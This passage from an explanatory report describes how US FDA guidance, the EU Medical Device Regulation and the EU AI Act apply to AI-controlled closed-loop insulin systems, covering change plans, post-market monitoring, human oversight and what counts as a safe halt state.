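The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates these devices. According to Zhou and colleagues, it recommends that insulin systems cope with wrong sensor readings and inappropriate doses, and that makers simulate such errors during development. In 2023 guidance on closed-loop control of the body more generally, the FDA asks makers to consider differences between patients, loss of the sensor signal, a fallback mode, and users who rely too heavily on the automation. FDA guidance is not binding, but a maker that departs from it has to justify the alternative.

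Retraining a learned controller would often require a new application to the FDA, but since a 2022 change in the law, the agency can approve a plan for future changes in advance. Under its guidance for AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, the plan should describe the changes, explain how they will be tested, and assess their benefits and risks. The maker can then release updates that stay within the plan. This suits a controller that needs regular retraining, but the tests have to include unfamiliar patients, given the losses that Kwon and colleagues measured.

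After a device is released, its maker must report deaths and serious injuries linked to it, as well as malfunctions that could cause them. A draft FDA guidance of January 2025 also recommends monitoring whether an AI-enabled device's performance changes in use. An insulin enforcer that withholds too much insulin might not cause any one event that has to be reported, so its maker would need to look for the problem in the glucose records.

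The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts closed-loop systems in its highest risk class if their measurements largely determine the treatment. An independent body must assess these systems before sale. Makers must also collect evidence from their use and report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. Devices certified under the older rules can stay on the market until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class, if they meet certain conditions.

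The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI in products that need independent assessment. These duties cover data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and monitoring after sale. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed removing medical devices from the group of products to which the duties apply directly.

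The Act requires makers to help users stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on a system, and to let users halt it "in a safe state". For an insulin pump, which state is safe depends on the patient's condition at the time. Returning to a preset background rate is reasonable when glucose is steady, and Control-IQ does this when it loses the sensor signal for long enough. For the person at 130 mg/dL with 1.5 units still active, the preset rate would add insulin to a dose that is already too large.
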